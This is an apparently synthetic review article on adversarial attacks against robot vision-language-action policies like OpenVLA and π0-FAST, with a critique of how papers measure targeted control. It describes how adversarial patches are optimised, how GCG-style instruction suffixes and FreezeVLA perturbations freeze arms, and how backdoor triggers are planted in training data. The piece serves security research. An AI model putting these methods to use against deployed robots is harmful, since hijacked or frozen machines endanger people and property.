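# Targeted manipulation of robot policies: forcing a chosen action sequence and how errors build up across control steps

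## How a robot policy turns images and instructions into movement

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Engineers used to write these functions by hand, but researchers now train many of them from recorded demonstrations. The most general of these trained policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. A trained policy depends on its inputs and its training data, so anyone who can alter either may be able to change how the robot moves. In targeted manipulation, an attacker tries to make the robot carry out a particular action, sequence of actions or physical result chosen beforehand, rather than just fail at its task.

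A robot's outputs, unlike an image classifier's, change its later inputs. Each movement alters the scene shown in the next image, so one error can lead to another. Small errors may add up to a missed grasp, which is enough for an attacker who only wants the robot to fail. Forcing a specific result is harder because the robot drifts into positions the attacker did not plan for. The strength of both effects depends a good deal on how the policy represents its actions and how often it takes in a new image.

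### One instruction, followed through the loop

Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" and the policy is OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters that most published attacks on vision-language-action models (VLAs) target. A camera takes a picture of the table. Two image encoders turn patches of the picture into lists of numbers, a small network converts these into a form that a language model can process, and Llama 2, Meta's language model, processes them together with the words of the instruction. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, its developers further trained an existing vision-language model on 970,000 robot demonstrations so that it outputs codes for movement instead of words. The arm then makes one small movement, the camera takes a new picture with the gripper slightly nearer the bowl, and the cycle repeats.

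Each executed action in this cycle is a control step. A complete attempt, from the starting scene to success or timeout, is a rollout. OpenVLA runs about six cycles a second on a good consumer graphics card. It keeps no history, receiving only a single image and the instruction at each time step (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). An attack's earlier effects can therefore influence the policy only through the current positions of the arm and objects.

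A robot policy may well perform worse when it runs at the wrong speed, even if its predictions are about as accurate. In the OpenVLA experiments, success on eight real-robot tasks fell from 71.3% to 58.1% when the developers stored the model's weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory, with 80 rollouts for each version. Yet on recorded data the 8-bit model predicted actions about as accurately as the original. The developers attribute the drop to speed, because the 8-bit model ran at 1.2 steps a second on their hardware, while the robot's controller expected five. A 4-bit version, which ran at three steps a second, had a success rate of 71.9%. This evidence is only suggestive, since the drop for the 8-bit model is a little under two standard errors.

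### The seven-part action

At each control step OpenVLA outputs seven numbers:

A = [Δx, Δy, Δz, Δroll, Δpitch, Δyaw, gripper]

The first three components of the action move the hand along the three axes of space, the next three rotate it about those axes, and the last opens or closes the gripper. Each component is one degree of freedom (DoF), and papers on attacks often number them from 1 to 7. These components are different from the arm's joints, although the Franka arm common in this research also has seven joints. A separate controller works out how the joints must turn.

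The six movement components are relative actions, meaning they specify a change from the hand's current pose ("a little to the left") rather than a destination. The hand's position is therefore its starting point plus the sum of all movements so far, and a small constant bias can move it a long way if nothing corrects it. The gripper command instead sets a state, open or closed.

A language model picks tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA represents each of these numbers as a token. For each component, it divides the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions into 256 equal bins and assigns a token to each bin. The Llama vocabulary had too few spare entries for 256 new tokens, so these replaced its 256 least-used ones. To act, the model outputs seven tokens in order, one for each component, and a decoder turns each back into the number for its bin. No token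 stands for a movement outside the percentile interval, so even an attacker with complete control of the output can move the arm only a modest distance per step and needs many steps in a row to get it across the table.

The bins are narrow. Developers usually rescale the interval to run from −1 to 1, which makes each bin 2/256 wide, or just under 0.008. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the gap between neighbouring bins as about 0.007 and reports that a shift to the next bin has minimal effect on what the robot does. An attack that changes bin 129 to bin 130 therefore produces a wrong classification, as changing "cat" to "dog" would in an ordinary classifier, but the robot's hand still goes to almost the same place.

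For this reason, Wang and colleagues designed an attack objective based on physical distance, which pushes the predicted action toward the far end of its range. They compared it with a generic objective that only makes the correct bin less likely. For movement along the x-axis in simulation, the generic attack shifted the output by 14.1% of the largest possible error and the distance-based attack by 21.0%, but both made the robot fail in 99.8% of rollouts. The narrow bins evidently did not protect OpenVLA from the generic attack, which must have pushed many predictions well past the neighbouring bin.

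### Compressed tokens and continuous actions

Binning is the most common way to represent actions in VLAs, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), but it works poorly for fast control. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed why in *FAST* with a toy problem. They trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four points and varied only the number of time steps at which they sampled the curve, from 25 to 800. With binned tokens, the error rose steeply as the number of steps increased, until the model did almost nothing but repeat its first value. At a high sampling rate, each token is nearly the same as the one before, so a model can score well in training by copying the previous token.

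The FAST method compresses the movement before turning it into tokens. It takes about a second of actions and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images, to each component. This rewrites the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding removes the waves that contribute little, and a further compression step merges common combinations of the remaining numbers into single tokens. One second of two-armed shirt folding at 50 control steps a second takes 700 tokens with binning but only 53 with FAST. For simple one-armed data at five steps a second, the count falls only from 35 to 20.

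π0-FAST, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, works this way. A token in such a policy no longer stands for one direction of movement at one moment, which matters to an attacker, since a method that pushes the "x-axis token" toward its largest value has nothing to push. When Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested existing attacks on several VLAs, they could not run the two untargeted methods of Wang and colleagues on π0-FAST at all, because both methods require bins.

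Other policies do without action tokens. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) generated robot actions in the way that image generators produce pictures, by starting from random noise and refining it. The original π0, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) presented in *π0*, uses a close relative of this technique, flow matching. In training, the developers take a demonstrated sequence of actions A and a sample of random noise ε, and blend them:

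x(τ) = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. A network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, A − ε, given the blend, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. When the robot runs, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps along the predicted direction to produce 50 future actions. These actions are continuous values rather than bins or tokens from a vocabulary, so an attacker has to shift a whole continuous sequence at once. Flow matching is also quicker to run. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds for π0 to generate one second of actions, and roughly 750 for π0-FAST, which must produce its tokens one after another.

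The families overlap. *π\*0.6* (2025), a later model from the same company, was trained on both FAST tokens and continuous actions, and it outputs joint angles and gripper commands rather than relative hand movements. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) keeps the 256 bins but fills in the tokens for several time steps in parallel. Results on OpenVLA's seven tokens may not apply to these models.

### Chunks and replanning

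OpenVLA produces one action for every image. Most newer policies predict a chunk of several future actions, and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy takes in another image. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced action chunking in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, partly because errors in a learned policy can compound over time. Chunking also helps when a large model is slow, because one pass through the model can supply actions for many control steps.

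While the robot executes a chunk, it acts in open loop, meaning that new observations cannot correct its movement. Closed-loop control resumes when the policy replans from a new image. π0 predicts 50 actions but replans after 16 (0.8 seconds) on robots that run at 20 steps a second, and after 25 (half a second) on those that run at 50. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports predicting 16 actions and executing eight before replanning on simulated tasks. Some systems average overlapping chunks to smooth the motion. Black and colleagues tried this early on with π0, found that it hurt performance, and dropped it.

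With chunking, one altered image can control up to 25 movements instead of one, but the attacker can influence the policy only when it replans, which π0 does roughly once or twice a second. Whether this makes errors larger or smaller depends on how well the policy recovers from one image to the next.

### Where an attacker can act

The camera view is the most studied point of attack in this loop. An attacker can add an adversarial patch, an image region optimised to change the policy's output, either digitally or as a printed sheet of paper in the room. The instruction is another point of attack, since added or substituted words can also change the predicted action. Both kinds of attack alter the policy's inputs while it runs and leave the trained model unchanged.

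A slower method is to slip altered demonstrations into the training set. This can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain object or phrase, is present. The robot otherwise performs normally, so an ordinary test may not reveal the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit targeted manipulation better than altered inputs do, because training can teach the policy a movement sequence it did not know before. That is plausible, but a backdoor requires a very different attacker, one who can influence how the model is produced rather than one who can place something in front of a camera.

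Attackers also differ in what they know. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker observes only outputs, such as the chosen actions. Yan and colleagues also mention an attack that falls between the two because it needs only the image encoder's weights.

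This distinction offers limited protection because OpenVLA's weights are public. An attacker can develop an attack on a downloaded copy, then try it on a robot whose own model they can't access. In a similar experiment, Wang and colleagues optimised patches on the general OpenVLA model using real-world recordings, then tested them on versions that its developers had trained further for simulated tasks. The most effective patch raised the failure rate to 100%, from an average of 23.5% without a patch. However, these models are closely related, so the result is only weak evidence that an attack would transfer to a policy with a different design.

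Finally, attacks differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the robot does what the attacker specified. If the bowl ends up on the floor, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack meant to put the bowl in the drawer has failed. Researchers sometimes disagree about which attacks are targeted. Wang and colleagues apply the term to an attack that holds one component of the action at a fixed value, but Li and colleagues class that attack with those that only cause failure.

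### LIBERO, the common test bed

Most of the numbers in this literature come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) designed it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and security researchers later adopted it. It contains 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, but attack papers generally use four suites of ten tasks. Every task in the Spatial suite is to put a bowl on a plate, and each scene has two identical bowls distinguished only by their location. The Object suite varies the object to pick up, and the Goal suite varies what to do with a fixed set of objects. The Long suite, also known as LIBERO-10, has longer tasks.

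The simulator checks the state of the scene against a list of conditions and ends the rollout as a success as soon as all of them hold. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the top drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside it. Wang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, for 500 rollouts per suite, and counted a rollout as a failure if it exceeded a step limit taken from the training data.

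Even without interference, OpenVLA fails in 11.6% of rollouts on the Object suite, 15.3% on Spatial, 20.8% on Goal and 46.3% on Long. A 50% failure rate under attack would therefore be a large increase on Object but a small one on Long. The test also does not measure the robot's route, so a robot that sweeps a cup off the table still passes if the bowl lands where it should. Nor does it distinguish a robot that an attacker has steered into putting the bowl in the drawer from one that never moved, since both count as failures.

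## What counts as reaching the attacker's target

Benchmarks count both a frozen robot and a steered one as failures, so telling them apart requires a precise statement of what the attacker wanted. In papers on robot policies, a target can be a single action value, a sequence of actions, an intermediate state or a final arrangement of objects. Evidence that an attack reached one of these is often weak evidence that it reached another.

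### The four targets

Suppose a robot is told to "put the bowl on the stove", but an attacker wants it to put the bowl on a plate that is also on the table. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* to argue that making a robot persist in an action is not enough to control what it accomplishes. In the definitions below, a(t) is the seven-part action at control step t, aᵢ(t) is one component of it, s(t) is the state of the robot and objects after that step, and N is the last step.

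A held action is one value that the attacker wants at every step:

aᵢ(t) = v for all t

The attacker might set v to zero for movement along the x-axis, so the hand never moves in that direction, or hold all six movement components at zero to freeze the arm. Wang and colleagues call attacks of this kind "targeted". No single action, repeated at every step, can put the bowl on the plate, because the robot has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, and these stages need different commands.

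A prescribed sequence a*(1), …, a*(N) can give a different action for each step, and the attacker wants the robot to reproduce it:

a(t) ≈ a*(t) for all t

For the bowl, this could be a recording of the commands that once moved it to the plate. The commands are relative movements, so they work only in the arrangement where they were recorded. If the bowl is five centimetres further left, the gripper closes without grasping it.

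A target state s* leaves the route open. The attacker wants the robot to come within a tolerance γ of it at some point:

‖s(t) − s*‖ ≤ γ for some t

The distance may be measured over only part of the state, such as the position of the hand when the gripper closes. For example, an attacker could want the gripper to close five centimetres to the left of the bowl, regardless of the path the hand takes.

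A final outcome concerns only how things stand at the end:

h(s(N)) ∈ Y

Here h reduces the full state to the relations that matter for the task, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and Y is the set of relations the attacker would accept. Many action sequences end with the bowl on the plate, but many others fail to put it there even though each step looks sensible.

The attacker's target can be an exact sequence of actions or a final outcome, such as the bowl ending up on the plate. Performing the sequence doesn't guarantee the outcome, and the robot can reach the outcome through other movements. A small detour breaks an exact sequence, but the policy can still bring the bowl to the plate if it corrects itself afterwards.

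### Measures with no target in them

The most common measure is the failure rate, 1 − SR, where SR is the share of rollouts that complete the instructed task. The formula contains no target, so it cannot test for any of the four. Yan and colleagues write that it "can also be interpreted as the attack success rate". Li and colleagues call the same quantity the "untargeted attack success rate", which is clearer.

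The label "attack success" causes the most trouble when the attack has a target. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) optimises a patch to force a chosen action, but defines "attack success" as the share of rollouts that fail. Wang and colleagues also report the main results of their targeted attack as failure rates. A failure rate can understate the attacker's control as well as overstate it. When Wang and colleagues held rotation about the x-axis at zero, most rollouts on the Object suite still completed the task, which they attribute to the tasks needing little of that rotation.

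Wang and colleagues supplement the failure rate with the normalised action discrepancy (NAD). For each attacked component, they divide the distance between the robot's action and the correct one by the largest distance possible within the allowed range, then take the average:

NAD = average over i of |aᵢ − aᵢ(correct)| / dᵢ(max)

If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the farthest possible value is −1, which is 1.2 away. Outputs of −0.4 and 0.8 are both 0.6 from the correct value, so both have an NAD of 50%, even though they move the hand in opposite directions. NAD therefore measures how wrong an action is, but not whether the attacker chose it. An attack that holds a component at zero could work perfectly and still have an NAD close to zero wherever the correct movement is small.

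Trajectory deviation, which compares whole paths, has the same limit. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports this measure for two policies on 13 tasks, with a textured sphere three centimetres wide in the scene. Average success fell by 31.2% to 39.9%, and the robot's position was off by 19% to 27%, even in attempts that partly succeeded. This is good evidence that the sphere disturbed the robot's movements in ways a pass-or-fail test would miss. But the paper measures deviation from the undisturbed path, because the attacker had not specified a target path.

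### Measures of a held action

The direct test for a held action is its distance from the target, |aᵢ(t) − v|, which is zero when the robot does exactly what the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues report this distance for patches covering 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image. Larger patches raised the failure rate and also brought the actions closer to the target, which is better evidence of control than any of the failure rates they report.

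Li and colleagues define the static success rate, for attacks meant to freeze the arm, as the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. They also apply it to TabVLA, a backdoor that makes the gripper open. In their real-robot example of that attack, the arm picks up a piece of fried chicken and drops it halfway. Because the arm moves in this example, the figures for TabVLA seem to measure something other than the stated definition.

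Han and colleagues use a more flexible measure, attack precision. For each rollout they take the share of steps that match the target action, then average over M rollouts:

AP = (1/M) Σⱼ (matching steps in rollout j / all steps in rollout j)

In their results, attack precision was well below the failure rate. With white-box access to OpenVLA, their patch made every rollout fail, but attack precision was 82.0%. With black-box access, 86.0% of rollouts failed and attack precision was 67.3%, so at about a third of the steps in an average rollout, the action was not the one the attacker had chosen.

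Attack precision also needs a baseline, because OpenVLA matched the target action in 25.0% of steps with no patch in view, and in up to 32% on one suite. This is presumably because a working robot often pauses or moves very little. Han and colleagues conclude that the optimised patch caused the freezing, rather than the mere presence of a patch. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because the baseline for attack precision had no patch, and an ordinary patch might also have raised the figure.

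Attack precision also doesn't depend on the order of the steps. An arm that freezes for the first 80% of a rollout and then works normally has the same precision as one that freezes for four steps in every five, although the physical results could be very different.

### Measures of a sequence, a state and an outcome

Li and colleagues evaluate their backdoor, BackdoorVLA, by its targeted success rate, which they define as the share of rollouts with the trigger present in which the robot carries out the attacker's action sequence. They call this measure strict because the robot must reproduce the sequence exactly. But their main text gives no numerical tolerance, and two rollouts that look identical will rarely contain identical commands. The target sequences were also demonstrations of ordinary tasks, such as putting the chicken on a plate, so an observer could easily mistake a completed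 task for a reproduced sequence.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) defines its criteria in more detail. It studies SmolVLA, a small policy that predicts 50 actions at a time, and compares each predicted chunk with a target sequence in three ways. Step-coverage is the share of individual steps that match. Chunk-match is stricter and requires the whole chunk to fall within a set distance of the target. The third measure uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence in time before comparing it with the other, so the right movement still counts if it is a little too slow. All three are computed on 100 recorded images rather than in rollouts. They can show that the policy predicts the target sequence from a given view, but not that it would keep doing so as the robot moved and its view changed.

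For target states, the most careful measure comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, who object to counting every failure as a success. They plant backdoors that make the gripper close or open too early or in the wrong place, by an amount the attacker sets. At the first step t* when the gripper closes, they take the position of the hand, e(t*), and subtract the position of the object. The attack succeeds if the difference is close enough to the attacker's chosen offset Δ:

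‖e(t*) − e(object) − Δ‖₁ < γ

The subscript 1 means that the errors along the three axes are added. If Δ is five centimetres to the left of the bowl, the attack succeeds when the gripper closes there but not when it closes five centimetres to the right, although the robot misses the bowl either way. The test covers only the first time the gripper closes, so an attack could still count as successful if the robot missed as planned, opened its gripper, tried again and finished the task.

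Puthumanaillam and colleagues test for a final outcome. Their attack changes a few characters of the instruction, and it succeeds only if the attacker's outcome holds at the end and the instructed one does not:

success = 1 if h(s(N)) ∈ Y(attacker) and h(s(N)) ∉ Y(instructed), otherwise 0

The altered instruction must also still read like the original. For OpenVLA, 94.6% of attacked rollouts failed the instructed task, 93.2% reached the attacker's outcome, and 91.8% met every condition. The failure rate would have been a fair guide to the attacker's control in this experiment, but we can tell only because the rates were reported separately.

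For each starting scene, the researchers searched for a wording that worked and then checked it with one rollout in the same scene. The 91.8% is the share of scenes in which the search found a working attack, so it doesn't measure how likely a given wording is to work in a new scene.

### Where the measures disagree

The table applies four of these measures to the robot that should put the bowl on the stove, with an attacker who wants the bowl on the plate. The targeted success rate here is measured against a recorded sequence of movements that puts the bowl on the plate.

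| What the robot does | Failure rate | Static success rate | Targeted success rate | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes at the start | success | success | failure | failure |
| Knocks the bowl to the floor by accident | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Makes the recorded movements, but the gripper closes beside the bowl | success | failure | success | failure |
| Puts the bowl on the plate by another route | success | failure | failure | success |

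A frozen arm counts as success if the attacker wanted to stop the robot, but not if they wanted it to move the bowl. Closing the gripper beside the bowl also fails to move it, but is the goal of some attacks in *TrapVLA*. Researchers therefore need to fix the target before they look at the rollouts. Otherwise, they can describe almost any failure as intended. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose each target before they searched for an attack.

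### Failures without an attack

The hardest case is a task that the policy would have failed anyway. Wang and colleagues measured OpenVLA's failure rate without any attack at 23.5% on average and 46.3% on Long. An attack that did nothing would have those same figures as its "attack success rate". A patch of random noise raised the average failure rate to 28.3%.

Even an ordinary-looking patch can do more than that. With a natural image patch that they had not optimised, Han and colleagues found a failure rate of 39.5% on average and 67% on the Long suite. Their figures without a patch are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, so the results with and without the patch may not come from the same set of runs. The 39.5% is still a useful baseline. Han and colleagues had no comparable black-box attack on OpenVLA to test their method against, so they adapted the targeted attack of Wang and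 colleagues to use only the policy's outputs. They report an average success rate of 42.3% for this adaptation, which is less than three points above the ordinary patch, and it did worse than the patch on the Object and Long suites. These results give little sign that the adaptation achieved more than an ordinary patch would.

A simple correction is to ask what share of the rollouts that would have succeeded were spoiled by the attack:

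spoiled share = (F(attack) − F(clean)) / (1 − F(clean))

One patch from Wang and colleagues, which held a single rotation component at zero, raised the failure rate F on Long from 46.3% to 62.6% of rollouts. The success rate fell by 16.3 points from 53.7%, so the spoiled share is 16.3 / 53.7, or about 30%.

The correction assumes that an attack never turns a failure into a success, which is not always true. In a simulated task in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), OpenVLA picked up a drinks can in only 10% of rollouts. Two standard attacks on the camera image raised its success rate by 28 and 33 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the attacks disrupting a systematic mistake, and it excludes the task from its comparisons. Excluding it is reasonable, but the case shows that an attack can greatly change a robot's behaviour while lowering its failure rate.

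Other papers report failure rates relative to a baseline. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that its patch increased OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 74.7% relative to clean conditions, but by 53.0% relative to random noise. The smaller figure better estimates the effect of the optimisation. The paper also reports a clean failure rate of 26.9% on the Goal suite, while Wang and colleagues reported 20.8%, so a baseline taken from another paper can be off by several percentage points.

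*BadVLA* (2025), which presents a backdoor, compares the altered model with an unaltered one:

ASR = min(1, (1 − SR(trigger) / SR₀(trigger)) × SR(no trigger) / SR₀(no trigger))

ASR is the attack success rate and SR₀ is the success rate of the unaltered model. Suppose the unaltered model completes 80% of rollouts with or without the trigger, while the altered one completes 20% with it and 76% without it. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%, compared with a plain failure rate of 80%. The formula does not count failures that the trigger object would cause in any model. It still measures only disruption, and it combines damage and stealth into one number.

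Li and colleagues instead tested BadVLA with the plain failure rate, but they caution that failures "may arise either from the attack or from the model's inherent limitations" and call for more refined evaluation. Their own results suggest that the problem is serious. They report an average success rate of 39.45% for the distance-based attack of Wang and colleagues against SpatialVLA, another open-source policy. The copies of SpatialVLA that they trained for BackdoorVLA failed in 39.0% of rollouts with no trigger present. The rates for individual suites are also close, with 82.8% under attack and 81% without a trigger on Long. The attack may have had almost no effect, though the match is only suggestive because these are different copies of the model.

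Puthumanaillam and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only cases where the policy completes both the instructed task and the attacker's task when openly asked to do each. A failure under attack is then much easier to attribute to the attack, but the result covers fewer cases. On Long, OpenVLA could do the attacker's task on request only 48.1% of the time, so the reported 86.0% success there amounts to at most about 41% of all the cases they selected.

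A failure rate clearly above that of an ordinary patch supports a claim of disruption, and NAD or trajectory deviation can show how severe the disruption was. A claim of control needs a target fixed in advance and a comparison with how often the robot reaches that target without the attack. If those requirements are met, the distance to the target, the static success rate and attack precision can support a claim of control over an action. The targeted success rate can support a claim of control over a sequence if the tolerance is stated, and the offset test in *TrapVLA* can support a claim of control over a state. Only the joint test supports the claim that an attacker decided where the bowl ended up.

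## Holding a chosen action from step to step

A held action is the simplest of these targets, because the attacker wants the same output whatever the camera shows. But the image changes at every control step, so a patch that makes the policy output the chosen value in one image may have no effect a second later, when the gripper is closer to the bowl and partly hides it. The attacker therefore needs one alteration that works across many images.

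### One patch for many images

Wang and colleagues call their method the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA). The attacker chooses one or more components of the action and a target bin for each, such as the bin for no movement along the x-axis. OpenVLA assigns a probability to each of the 256 bins and outputs the most likely one, so the patch has to make the target bin the most likely. Wang and colleagues measure how far a patch is from doing this with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target bin's probability:

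L(δ) = average over images x of Σᵢ −log pᵢ(tᵢ | x + δ)

Here δ is the patch, x + δ is the image with the patch in it, and tᵢ is the target bin for component i. The sum covers only the components under attack. A component adds 4.6 to the total if the policy gives its target bin a probability of 1%, but about 0.1 if the probability is 90%. The search lowers L by using the model's gradients to adjust the patch's pixels, so it needs white-box access.

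Averaging over many recorded images lets a single patch work from step to step. The logarithm also helps because it gives bad cases more weight. One image in which the target bin has a probability of 0.1% adds as much to the total as about 65 images in which it has 90%. This favours patches that work at least a little in every scene over patches that work perfectly in some scenes and not at all in others. Wang and colleagues also rotate and skew the patch at random during the search so that it tolerates changes in viewing angle.

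If the attacker forces only the x-axis value, the policy still generates the other six components of the action. OpenVLA outputs its tokens in order, so it generates the other six with the forced value already in its input. It may partly adapt to that value, or the value may disrupt the rest of the action.

Wang and colleagues' two untargeted objectives require the correct action for every image, whereas TMA requires only the target. Their distance-based attack moves the probability-weighted average of the bins toward the end of the range farther from the correct value (−1 if the correct value is 0.2, +1 if it is −0.2), so its effects at different steps can partly cancel out. Their position-based attack treats the three translations as a single 3D vector and turns it away from the correct direction. TMA uses the same target value at every step. Its cross-entropy loss depends only on the target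 bin's probability, so probability placed on a neighbouring bin does not reduce the loss, even though that bin would move the hand almost identically.

It is unclear how much of a task the attacker must see in advance. A separate group, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made patches from only the opening part of a rollout, applied them to all later images, and reported large drops in task success. However, they aimed to disrupt the robot's path, which is easier than holding an action at one value.

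### How close the output came to the target

Wang and colleagues set the target to zero in their main experiments. Patches made in simulation to hold x-axis movement at zero caused 99.5% of rollouts to fail. Zero is a weak test of control, though, because many normal movements are already close to it. In supplementary experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried to hold x-axis movement at half and full strength in each direction. The table gives the mean distance between output and target, on the usual scale from −1 to 1, and the failure rate averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

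| Target | Mean distance, patches from simulation | Failure rate | Mean distance, patches from real recordings | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 82.5% | 0.055 | 62.5% |
| −0.5 | 0.049 | 87.8% | 0.071 | 68.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.132 | 78.4% | 0.103 | 63.8% |
| −1.0 | 0.107 | 74.2% | 0.121 | 58.3% |

A distance of 0.072 is about nine bins. A policy whose x-axis movements averaged zero would miss a target of 0.5 by at least 0.5 on average, and a target of 1.0 by 1, so the patches removed most of that distance. They must have done more than stop the arm, because a stationary arm would also miss these targets by 0.5 or 1.

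But an average distance can include occasional large errors. The output cannot exceed 1.0, so a mean distance of 0.132 from that target means an average output of 0.868. The policy might have output about 0.87 every time, or it might have output exactly 1.0 in 93% of cases and moved at full strength in the opposite direction in the rest.

The failure rates suggest that the patch did not force the target action at every step. A hand that always moves at nearly full strength in one direction can hardly put a bowl on a plate, yet 21.6% of rollouts with a target of 1.0 succeeded. The patch probably had little effect on the policy in those rollouts. Such lapses might also explain the odd result that driving the hand at full strength caused fewer failures than holding its x-axis movement at zero.

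It is also doubtful that the distances come from the rollouts. Patches made from real recordings missed their targets by about as much as those made in simulation (0.088 against 0.090 on average), but their average failure rate was 17 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute a gap in their other measure, NAD, to differences between the recorded datasets, so they seem to have computed NAD on recordings. If they measured these distances in the same way, the figures are good evidence that one patch can pull the output toward a chosen value in many images of normal behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it still does so once the robot has left its normal path. The plots of individual rollouts are more direct evidence. In those with a target of zero, the hand covered a noticeably smaller range along the x-axis.

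### Other policies and real arms

In these results, Wang and colleagues use "physical" for patches that they optimised on BridgeData V2, a set of about 60,000 real robot recordings, but tested in the LIBERO simulator. They also ran 100 trials on a real UR10e arm, with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They included only tasks that the policy could complete without a patch, and about 43% of attempts failed with one. The patch in those trials came from the distance-based untargeted attack, so the trials are not evidence that a patch can hold a chosen action on a real robot.

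Li and colleagues later reran TMA on three policies. Under the attack, OpenVLA failed in 100% of rollouts, SpatialVLA in 54.65% and π0-FAST in 24.75%. These rates may include failures that would have happened without the attack. Backdoored copies of SpatialVLA and π0-FAST provide a rough baseline, since they failed in 39.0% and 24.5% of rollouts when no trigger was present. By that comparison, TMA had a moderate effect on SpatialVLA and perhaps none on π0-FAST.

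The results are less consistent across individual suites. With SpatialVLA, 60% of rollouts on the Spatial suite failed under attack, against 22% for the copy with no trigger, but on Object the rates were almost equal. With π0-FAST, the attacked policy failed more often than the copy on Spatial (26% against 10%) but less often on Goal (15.8% against 26%). Separately trained copies could easily differ by several percentage points, so only the larger gaps are informative.

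Li and colleagues also printed the patch from simulation and placed it in front of a Franka arm running π0-FAST. They report that 42.5% of trials failed, counting any kind of failure. In the example they show, the arm loses control and hits a rubbish bin, which doesn't look like a successfully held action. On the same arm, the π0-FAST copies with backdoors failed 40% of the time without a trigger. The printed patch may therefore have caused few additional failures, although a backdoor can make a policy less reliable even without its trigger.

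Patches also show little sign of transferring to unrelated designs. Wang and colleagues made untargeted patches with OpenVLA and tested them on LLaRA, a different policy, in another simulator. The failure rate rose by at most 6 to 15 points, depending on task difficulty. They did not test TMA this way, but a patch that barely disrupts a policy is unlikely to control it.

### Attack text in the instruction

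An instruction has an advantage over a patch because OpenVLA receives the same words with every new image, whereas the arm's movement can hide a patch or change the angle at which it appears. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first developed to make chatbots give answers they would normally refuse. It uses gradients to find replacement tokens that make a chosen output more likely, and keeps the replacements that help. For a VLA, the chosen output is the tokens of an action rather than the beginning of a forbidden answer.

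The text has to influence the policy more than the camera image does, or the policy will return to its task as soon as the scene looks different. Jones and colleagues report that the effect often persists as the robot moves. Li and colleagues tested the attack, which they call RoboGCG, on three policies and measured the static success rate, the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. The rate was 79.05% on OpenVLA (ranging from 69.27% on the Long suite to 83.93% on Goal), 6.92% on SpatialVLA and zero on π0-FAST.

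These figures are easier to interpret than failure rates because a working robot rarely stands still for a whole rollout. But they hardly test whether the text keeps working as the images change, since an arm that freezes at the start keeps receiving nearly the same image. Making the hand move left at half speed for the whole rollout would be a harder test, because the image would change at every step.

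*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later used text for a broader aim, degrading the robot's performance without holding it to one action. It trained a language model to make small, plausible edits to instructions. Across six policies on LIBERO, these edits reduced task success by 20.6% and made action sequences 55% longer. Such an attack can succeed even if the robot makes different mistakes in each scene.

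### Making the robot stand still

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that stillness is an especially suitable target for attacks that alter the camera image. An attack that holds any other action has to keep working as the scene changes, and a carefully tuned alteration may fail once the arm's movement changes the view. A still robot keeps its view, so for a policy without memory, such as OpenVLA, the effect can sustain itself: the policy outputs no movement, the next image is almost the same as the last, and the policy again outputs no movement.

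FreezeVLA slightly alters pixels across the whole image instead of adding a patch. The attacker has white-box access to the policy but doesn't know which instruction the user will give. For OpenVLA, the target is a token that means "do nothing". For the other policies, it is the token that ends an action sequence, so that the policy returns no further movements.

The method alternates between two searches to find one image that freezes the policy under many instructions. The first starts from a set of plausible instructions, finds the most influential word in each, and replaces it with a synonym if that makes freezing less likely. The second adjusts the image until it freezes the policy despite these harder instructions. The synonyms can stop making sense, as when "put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and eventually "put the bowl on the see cable car".

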